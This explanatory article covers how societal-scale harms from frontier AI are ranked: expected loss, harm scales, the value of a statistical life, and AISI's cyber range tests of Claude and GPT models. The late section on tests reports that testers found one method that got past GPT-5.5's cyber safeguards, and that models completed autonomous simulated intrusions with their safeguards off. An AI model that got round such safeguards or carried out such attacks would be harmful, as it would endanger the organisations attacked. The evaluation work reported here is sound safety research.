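# How the societal-scale harms of frontier AI models are ranked

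## What is ranked and what a ranking needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use them to write software, get answers to medical questions and run errands online, and some use them to do damage. A societal-scale harm is damage large enough to matter to a whole society, whether it comes in one event or adds up over many people. Ranking these harms means putting them in order of importance, usually because someone doesn't have the time or money to deal with all of them.

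*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) based its survey of 272 experts on a catalogue of 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which fit into 24 groups. A developer has to decide which of these risks to test a new model for, which safeguards to build first, and whether to release the model. A government has to decide what to regulate and what its own testers should examine. These decisions do not all need the same ranking. Someone planning tests wants to know what a model could do with its safeguards off, while someone deciding on a release wants to know what could still go wrong with them on.

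Break-ins and scams are hard to rank against each other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a tester has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through its hardest range in every completed run, without human help and even though nobody had planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Because the network was simulated, no real company lost anything.

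A scam tool, or a chatbot that leaves some of its lonelier users worse off, does modest harm to each of many people. These are consumer harms, or harms to people as users or targets of AI products, and they are already happening. Saeri and colleagues count deepfake fraud and privacy violations among the risks that hurt people daily. Suppose a voice-cloning tool helps swindlers take $300 from each of two million people in a year. The losses would total $600 million, but few of the victims would make the news.

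### The terms

A capability is something a model can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it to do harm. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, completed one of AISI's easier ranges in three of ten attempts. The range is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. A harm is actual damage, such as a hospital losing its patient records to an intruder. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers mostly set their limits on capability and use it as a stand-in for risk. They object that this often neglects outside circumstances, such as which threats exist.

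Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. A blackout that costs $20 billion is more severe than a break-in that costs one company $500 million. Likelihood is the probability that a harm of a given severity happens within a stated period. Without the period, the probability means little. Ziosi and colleagues cite the example of US aviation, which limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour.

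Expected loss combines severity and likelihood. Multiply each possible loss (L) by its probability (p) and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

In another made-up example, a hacking model adds a 1% chance per year of the $20 billion blackout and a 10% chance of the $500 million break-in. Its expected loss is $200 million plus $50 million, or $250 million a year, so it ranks below the scam tool, at $600 million. If the chance of the blackout is 3% instead, the hacking model's expected loss is $650 million and it ranks above the scam tool. Probably no one can confidently tell a 1% chance of such an event from a 3% chance, which is a fair part of why people disagree about the order.

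Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. If scammers with older tools would have taken $400 million from the same people anyway, the new tool adds only $200 million, which is less than the $250 million in the first version of the example. That version was unfair because it compared all losses from scams with only the additional losses from hacking.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to elicit prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that get through are part of the residual risk, but that figure doesn't measure it, because an attacker whose request fails can try another one.

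### The EPA's attempt in 1987

In 1986 and 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to rank pollution problems in much the same way. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 problems, from indoor radon to oil spills. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as haze, without combining the four rankings, and counted only the risk that remained under existing controls. Morgenstern, who ran the EPA office behind the project, reported in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks. In polls, chemical waste disposal ranked high among public worries and indoor air pollution ranked low, while the staff's risk estimates put them in roughly the opposite order. GAO,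 the audit office of the US Congress, attributed part of the gap to the dozen or so statutes, each with different standards, that left EPA little room to set priorities by risk. Morgenstern did not conclude that the priorities were wrong. Industrial water pollution looked small partly because EPA had put so much work into controlling it, and the staff had not examined what more effort would achieve or cost in any area. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by EPA's Science Advisory Board, still favored comparing risks but recommended that the agency focus on where it could reduce risk most, rather than on where risk was greatest.

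### Places and amounts

An ordinal ranking gives only the order of the harms. Other rankings also measure how far apart the harms are, in deaths, dollars or some other unit.

The ranks in EPA's cancer list don't show how large the estimates were or how strong the evidence was. Indoor radon tied for first with workers' exposure to chemicals. EPA estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year. For workers, it estimated about 250 cases from four substances, but knew that they might be exposed to more than 20,000. The tie therefore rested on a judgement about the substances without estimates. Further down, municipal waste sites and contaminated sludge ranked 16th and 17th, with about 40 estimated cancers each. Several members of the cancer group were uneasy about numbering the problems because numbers would imply more accuracy than the data had. The group kept the numbers but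 also sorted the problems into five broad categories, and admitted that the lines between the categories were somewhat arbitrary.

In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) recommends simple, fully quantitative models over qualitative ranking, with managers reviewing the results. People who prefer qualitative ranking reply that it is more transparent and needs less data. The better choice depends largely on the decision. A ranking is enough for a team that can take on only one more problem. Dividing a budget between fraud and hacking, or deciding whether a risk justifies holding back a model for a month, requires at least rough estimates of the size of each risk.

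### The choices behind every ranking

Anyone who ranks harms makes six choices, whether or not they state them: which harms to list and how finely to divide them, what period to cover, which population to consider, what unit to measure severity in, what baseline to compare against, and whether to take safeguards into account.

Ranking harms over a short period favours those that are already happening. EPA's cancer group found a projection of 10,000 additional skin-cancer deaths a year by 2100 from ozone depletion too uncertain and ranked the problem seventh, noting that it would rank higher if the estimates were right. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the five years to late 2030. A ranking based only on last year's damage records would give no weight to the models that broke through AISI's range.

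The choice of population matters because the total harm across everyone can look very different from the risk to the people most exposed. Pesticide residues on food came third on EPA's cancer list, with an estimated 6,000 cases a year across the whole population. People who apply pesticides at work or at home face much higher individual risks, but they are few and account for about 100 cases a year. Because EPA ranked by the total, applying pesticides came several places lower. A chatbot that is harmless to most users but dangerous to a small number in a mental health crisis raises the same choice between ranking by total harm and ranking by the risk to the most exposed.

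A ranking also needs a unit of harm. No problem ranked high on all four of EPA's lists, or low on all four. Global warming, for example, had no identifiable cancer risk but ranked relatively high for ecological and welfare effects. Similarly, a scam tool would rank very low on a list that counts deaths but high on one that counts dollars. Putting both kinds of harm on one list requires deciding how large a financial loss is as bad as a given number of deaths. Saeri and colleagues, for example, use a scale that classes either 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

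Baselines vary a lot between AI developers. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a rise in the total risk. If a developer allows each new model to be 5% riskier than the one before, ten releases in a row can all pass and together raise the risk by 63%.

The comparison between break-ins and consumer harm depends most on whether safeguards are counted. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its test, so the result does not describe the models the public uses. Fraud losses and harmful chatbot conversations happen with whatever safeguards the products have, so comparing them with AISI's result means comparing a risk after safeguards with a risk before them. Either can be the right thing to measure. EPA's figures for the risk that remained under existing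 controls suited a decision about where to do more, but as Morgenstern acknowledged, they could not show what the agency would lose by doing less.

### Splitting and merging

Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining those categories requires value choices that can change the ranking.

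Suppose that AI-assisted cyberattacks have an expected loss of $12 billion a year: $7 billion from extortion, $3 billion from data theft and $2 billion from sabotage. Consumer harms come to $15 billion, with $6 billion from fraud, $5 billion from psychological injury and $4 billion from loss of privacy. These figures are invented too. Here are three ways of listing them:

| Place | Cyber merged, consumer harms split | Cyber split, consumer harms merged | Both split |
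|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattacks (12) | Consumer harms (15) | Extortion (7) |
| 2 | Fraud (6) | Extortion (7) | Fraud (6) |
| 3 | Psychological injury (5) | Data theft (3) | Psychological injury (5) |
| 4 | Loss of privacy (4) | Sabotage (2) | Loss of privacy (4) |
| 5 | | | Data theft (3) |
| 6 | | | Sabotage (2) |

The damage totals $27 billion in every column, but the ranking depends on how the harms are grouped. Cyberattacks rank first when they are a single entry and consumer harms are divided. When cyberattacks are split into three entries and consumer harms are merged, consumer harm ranks first, with more than twice the loss of the next entry. When both are split, one kind of cyberattack ranks first, although consumer harms are still the larger group.

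In real rankings, a harm's place can depend on how the categories are defined. EPA ranked "criteria" air pollutants, a regulated group that includes ozone and particulate matter, 22nd for cancer. It had counted their carcinogenic components under toxic air pollutants, which ranked sixth, and said a different definition would have moved the group up considerably. Drinking water ranked below abandoned hazardous waste sites, even though most of the cancer risk from those sites came from people drinking contaminated groundwater. The cancer group also left two problem areas unranked to avoid counting the same cancers twice. In the AI survey by Saeri and colleagues, cyberattacks share an entry with biological and other weapons, and offensive cyber skills also appear under "dangerous capabilities", so the survey doesn't show where cyber risks alone would rank.

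If a ranking gives the expected loss for each entry, a reader who dislikes the categories can more easily merge them and rank again, because expected losses add up as long as the entries don't overlap. Positions in a ranking can't be added this way, and probabilities can't simply be added either. If each of three kinds of cyberattack has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the merged entry's chance is between 4% and 12%, depending on how much the catastrophes would coincide. Morgan and colleagues think it could be useful to rank the same risks several times with different categories. They doubt that agencies have the resources or patience to do this, but suggest that other groups in society might.

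## Putting deaths, money and other losses on one scale

A harm scale is the usual tool for comparing deaths, money and losses that have no obvious unit, such as privacy. It is a table in which each row is a level of severity, each column is a kind of harm, and each cell gives the threshold at which that kind of harm reaches that level. Harms in the same row count as equally severe.

### A five-level scale

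Saeri and colleagues used a harm scale in their survey, a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The scale has five levels and ten kinds of harm. These are four of the columns, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data at most | Slight irregularities at most |
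| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Authoritarian takeover |
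| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, and human and civil rights. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, says the experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. If a thief copied the addresses of 1.2 million customers and the company spent $5 million cleaning up, the financial loss alone would make the harm substantial, but the privacy column would make it severe, the same level as a disaster that kills 500 people.

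The columns originated at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguished tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, but left severity for a later version. Mylius (2025) added the levels in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, for a tool that uses a language model to rate reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. Mylius claimed only that the levels measured severity within each column, not that a given level was equally bad in every column.

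Someone who wants to know whether privacy incidents are getting worse needs only one column of the severity table. Saeri and colleagues needed a single severity scale for each risk, so their experts had to compare different kinds of harm across each row. The team tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and then adjusted the thresholds. They acknowledge that the levels may still not match across columns, and suggest that fixing this would take a separate Delphi study.

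### The gap below $100 billion

This scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. The property column has the same gap. Saeri and colleagues confirm the gap and explain that it arose when they raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit for severe losses where it was. The trial had shown that $10 billion was too low, since some risks already cause more damage than that every year, and the new threshold was in line with other work on global catastrophes. An expert who expected losses of $50 billion therefore had to round up, round down or split the difference.

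The survey question also didn't specify whether to add up losses over time. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years". An expert who added up the losses over that period would count $20 billion a year as catastrophic, while one who thought in single years would need $100 billion. The first expert would therefore put a risk that already costs $10 billion a year halfway to the catastrophic level.

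The description of the top level doesn't match its number either. Saeri and colleagues describe a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but the number they give, $100 billion, is about 0.3% of what the US economy produces in a year. An expert who relied on the description would have given this level a far lower probability than one who relied on the number.

### Dollars per death

Dividing a pairing's money threshold by its number of people gives the dollars per death it implies. Two other definitions are useful to compare with the Delphi scale: "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for testing and releasing models, and "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

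| Definition | People | Money | Implied dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi scale | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | $20 million |

OpenAI's figure is the least precise. Reading its definition as 3,000 people and $300 billion gives $100 million per person, but 9,000 people and $200 billion would give $22 million, and 2,000 people and $900 billion would give $450 million. The three definitions also cover different kinds of financial loss. OpenAI's covers economic damage, which would include a factory's lost production after a cyberattack, whereas SB 53 covers damage to or loss of property.

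US regulators compare deaths with money using a figure called the value of a statistical life. In an example from EPA, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, which would prevent one death among them on average. Together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million. The health department's central estimate is $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

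At $14.1 million per death, a million deaths equal about $14 trillion, which is 141 times the $100 billion loss that the Delphi scale puts on the same level. A $100 billion loss would equal about 7,100 deaths. SB 53's $20 million per death is within the health department's range, although the law counts a serious injury the same as a death. OpenAI's figure is about seven times the regulators' value, so deaths meet its definition at about a seventh of the dollar value that financial losses must reach.

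The regulators' value is only a rough comparison because it is based on small risks to Americans. A worldwide value would be lower, since people with lower incomes can pay less for safety, but it would have to be 141 times lower to match the Delphi scale. Regulators also disagree about how to calculate the value. According to the Federal Register (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance in February 2026. The commission had proposed using twice the adult value for children, and the economist Kip Viscusi had told it there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

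The dollar value per casualty also changes within the Delphi scale. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per casualty. Level 5, the catastrophic level, starts at one million casualties or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per casualty. If Saeri and colleagues had kept the $1 million figure, a financial loss would have to reach $1 trillion to count as catastrophic.

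OpenAI now has two definitions of catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with laws in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. A break-in that destroys $5 billion of property is well above that threshold but far below the older framework's threshold for "severe harm". OpenAI explains that the definitions may differ because the older framework reflects its own practices rather than legal requirements. It set the older threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the older framework, so that definition may not last.

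### Thresholds and exchange rates

An exchange rate converts any number of deaths into dollars, which can then be added to the financial losses. A pair of thresholds doesn't allow this, so it is not strictly an exchange rate. For example, an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither of SB 53's thresholds, but at $20 million per death the combined loss would be $1.8 billion.

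People also choose thresholds for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. Saeri and colleagues moved theirs because too many present-day losses would otherwise have counted as catastrophic, so it would be unfair to conclude that they value a life at $100,000.

The pairing still decides which harms reach the top level. The cases in this table are invented, and the second column values each death at $14.1 million:

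| Case | Total loss | Delphi scale | OpenAI's "severe harm" (2025) | SB 53's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent, acting alone, attacks hospital networks and 20,000 people die | $282 billion | Severe | Met | Met |
| Scammers take $500 each from 300 million people in a year | $150 billion | Catastrophic | Not met | Not met |
| An AI agent, acting alone, steals $1.5 billion in one break-in | $1.5 billion | Severe | Not met | Met |
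| Chatbot conversations contribute to 400 separate deaths in a year | $5.6 billion | Severe | Not met | Not met |

With the regulators' value, the hospital attack is almost twice as bad as the scams. On the Delphi scale, the scams rank a level higher because $150 billion is enough for the top level and 20,000 deaths are not. Under OpenAI's definition, the hospital attack ranks higher because 20,000 deaths are more than enough for the top level, while $150 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". Someone who looked only at the top level would see fraud as the priority on the Delphi scale and hacking as the priority under OpenAI's definition.

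The Delphi scale's severe level is also very wide. It includes both the theft of $1.5 billion and the attack that kills 20,000 people, and would still include the attack if it killed 900,000.

### One incident or a year of them

In the last two rows of the table, the 400 deaths amount to almost four times the loss from the theft, but only the theft meets SB 53's thresholds. The law requires the harm to come from a single incident, and the deaths are spread over separate ones. If California counted yearly totals, the deaths would be eight times the threshold for deaths.

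SB 53 covers some fraud, since the conduct it lists includes theft by false pretense and its definition of property includes intangible property. But the model has to commit the theft without meaningful human oversight, which excludes most scammers who use AI as a tool. The loss from one incident also has to exceed $1 billion, which at $500 per victim would take more than two million victims.

An earlier draft of the bill covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A gang that ran the same scam for a year and took $500 from each of 2.5 million people would probably have qualified, because the $1.25 billion in losses came from one scheme. It would be harder to call those losses one incident, although SB 53 doesn't define the term and a court might read it broadly. An analysis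 for the California State Assembly shows that a draft also set the human threshold at 100 people rather than 50, with the same $1 billion threshold for money. The change to 50 people raised the implied value per person from $10 million to $20 million.

Counting single incidents has practical advantages. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and a company can do this for a break-in. It would have much more trouble noticing that its model had contributed to 400 deaths in different places, each with several other causes. Someone would have to estimate the total from surveys or samples, and the developer could dispute it. Another reason is that other laws can deal with ordinary fraud.

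But the single-incident rule is a poor fit for ranking harms because it excludes most consumer harm before anyone has compared its size with that of hacking. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a later version of Mylius's scale, has the same limitation. Its developers acknowledge that rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

Yearly totals can mislead in the other direction, because almost any nuisance counts as a catastrophe if it affects enough people. Kearsley values an hour of an American's unpaid time at $20.27. If a billion people each wasted five hours a year correcting chatbots' mistakes, the cost at that rate would be about $101 billion, just over the Delphi scale's catastrophic threshold. That may be a fair estimate of the waste, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. Anyone who uses totals has to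 decide whether small losses to many people should count in full.

### Harms without a unit

Privacy, trust and democratic norms have no natural unit, so people who build scales have to grade them in words. CSET avoided grading some of them by including a yes-or-no question in its AI Incident Database form on whether an incident violated human rights, civil liberties or democratic norms. This is easier to answer consistently, but a clerk wrongly turning away one voter and a government cancelling an election would both be recorded as "yes".

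Mylius's levels do distinguish between these cases, but the harms described at the same level in different columns aren't equally serious. On the Delphi scale, election interference is a minor harm, the same level as a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million. An authoritarian takeover is on the same level as the theft of 1.2 million addresses or a loss of $100 million, which a large company could survive. Compared with financial losses, the scale seems to understate damage to democracy and overstate data breaches.

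Saeri and colleagues raise this objection themselves about the top level, suggesting that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Some columns also combine different kinds of harm. The toxic content column, for instance, starts with minor profanity and ends with a global breakdown of truth and trust, and it is hard to see how any amount of profanity would add up to such a breakdown.

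Because the experts had to use the highest level that applied, one badly matched column could determine a risk's rating. Two experts might also give the same rating for different reasons, one thinking of money and the other of elections. Saeri and colleagues think some experts may have focused on financial harm because it was easier to quantify.

Ratings based on words are also less consistent. When Mylius spot-checked his tool, about 20% of the incidents seemed to have a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. These mismatches were more common in the qualitative columns than in those with numbers. In the middle of the financial column, one level is a factor of 100. The tool has since improved, and MIT reports that the current version agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But even if it graded privacy exactly as people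 do, that wouldn't show how a severe breach compares with a severe financial loss.

### Leaving a harm out

The usual reply to these objections is that leaving a harm out amounts to valuing it at zero. This became a public argument in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change came with a rule that weakened pollution limits for power plant turbines.

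EPA's reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), was that dollar figures had suggested more certainty than the evidence justified. In 1987, members of its cancer group had the same worry about numbered ranks. The agency said it would still estimate emission reductions and look for better ways to value the health effects. Critics replied that the analysis now gave these effects no monetary value, a point The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) also makes. Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that using a value of zero for lives saved was "unprecedented".

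The critics have the better argument when someone adds up costs and benefits in dollars, because the sum includes the cost of filters but not the tons of soot. EPA could answer that officials can consider the emissions separately, as readers of its four lists in 1987 could with cancer and ecological damage. But a single ranking requires weighting the effects somehow. A wide range, such as the health department's $6.6 million to $21.5 million per life, would show the uncertainty and still count the deaths in the total.

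The Delphi study had a similar problem with harm to AI systems themselves, which was one of the 24 risks but had no column. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it. The experts found this difficult and gave the risk low ratings. The team left the risk out of the main figures and warned readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant.

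Psychological injury has no column on the Delphi scale either, although it is the main harm in many of the worrying chatbot conversations. An expert could count it only through its effects, such as suicides, which fall under physical harm. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's 2025 definition mentions psychological injury. MIT's tracker has since added columns for psychological harm, the sexual exploitation of children, and epistemic harm, meaning damage to people's knowledge and beliefs.

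Health economists put such injuries into dollars by counting the quality-adjusted life years lost and giving each a dollar value. In this measure, a year of poor health counts as a fraction of a healthy one. Kearsley gives central values of $726,000 and $1,205,000 per quality-adjusted year, depending on how heavily an analyst discounts the future. Suppose a chatbot leaves 100,000 users depressed for a year, and the depression reduces their quality of life by a tenth. Together they lose 10,000 quality-adjusted years, worth $7.3 billion at the lower value and $12 billion at the higher one. On the Delphi scale, a financial loss of $7.3 billion would be severe, and one of $12 billion would fall into the gap below catastrophic.

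## What hacking tests show about cyber capability

The case for ranking hacking high rests largely on tests, because no one can count the losses from future cyberattacks the way they can count the losses fraud victims report. In these tests, a developer or an outside tester gives a model a computer system to break into. The tests measure capability, so estimating damage from them takes further assumptions about who would attack whom.

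### Puzzles and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A computer can check the answer, so no human grader is needed. Each puzzle mostly tests one skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

Models don't do the same thing every time, so testers run each puzzle several times and report the average success rate. A model with a 70% rate might solve seven puzzles out of ten every time and never solve the other three, or it might solve each of the ten in 70% of its attempts. The difference matters to an attacker who can try again, because a model that solves a puzzle 70% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in five attempts, but retrying doesn't help with a puzzle the model never solves.

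Real attacks involve dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A cyber range therefore tests whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has found and recover when something fails. Even a model that got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time would finish the whole attack in only about 19% of its attempts if it had no second chances.

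Testers score a model on a range by the number of runs in which it completes the attack, and often by the average number of steps it completes. Counting steps is useful for models that never finish, but the steps aren't equally hard, so completing 16 of 32 steps isn't necessarily half the work. Testers also record the time and resources a run uses. They often measure the resources in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, because a model that works longer uses more of them.

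### AISI's puzzles

AISI has a suite of 95 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. No model could solve the expert ones before April 2025. A year later, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 had 52.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 48.6%.

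The gap between the top two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, is too small to rank them. The AI Security Institute's April report on Mythos Preview gave that model 73%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss. Two competing developers also reached about the same level within weeks of each other, so holding back one company's model does less to keep the capability from attackers.

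The AI Security Institute also compares models with people. It gives each puzzle a length, which is the time a human expert would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

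The trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving one out only moves the February estimate of the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5 months. Results from similar tests on software engineering, run by the non-profit METR, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The puzzle lengths are less certain, because AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the puzzles and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

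By May the suite also had too few hard puzzles. Only six puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how far its ability exceeds what the test requires, a problem called saturation. AISI got a measurable result only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what the models can do.

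GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert puzzles, so the puzzles that take people longest are apparently not the hardest for models. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that are hard for people. An eight-hour task length therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a human expert can do in a working day.

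### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step range. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The range was easier to attack than most real networks in several ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but didn't claim that it could attack well-defended ones.

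In April, Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cautioned against concluding that factories and power plants were safe from the model, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial part. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. AISI pointed out that capability can jump without the release of a new model.

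These are AISI's range results for 2026:

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
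| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest range, and expected it to last. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. It left this out of Zero Energy to test whether a model could discover a route by itself, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

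Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The success rates don't distinguish the two models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

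GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which some news coverage compared with the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with creating it. A much better comparison would be the time skilled human attackers would need to break into the same network.

The conditions of the test pull in different directions:

| Condition | Effect on the difficulty |
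|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier |
| No security team watched the network or responded | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Easier |
| AISI planted no route | Harder than the earlier ranges |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Easier to navigate, but fewer ways in |

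The setup error is the most awkward of these problems. The models had no passwords or other login details, but they started in roughly the position of an intruder who already had a foothold in the company. The result is strong evidence that both Astra models can move through a small, carefully designed network on their own when nobody is monitoring it, but much weaker evidence that they could get in from outside. The range didn't test whether they could stay hidden or do serious damage. The result also can't be used to compare developers, since all three models were OpenAI's.

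The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. A model that can only apply known methods is mainly a danger to organisations that haven't fixed known weaknesses, but one that can do original research could also threaten those that have. So far this ability has appeared mostly in tests. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC had seen by late November exploited no new weaknesses.

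Testers have good reason to find out what a model can do without safeguards, because safeguards can fail. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a single method that got around them for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, dig.watch reports. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards again since then, so the result doesn't show how well the Astra models' safeguards work.

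### Memorised answers

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answer. Models learn from huge amounts of public text, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of the flaws they find. If a test uses one of those flaws, a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop a working attack from a known software flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material about the flaws during training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, the score is probably an average over repeated attempts.

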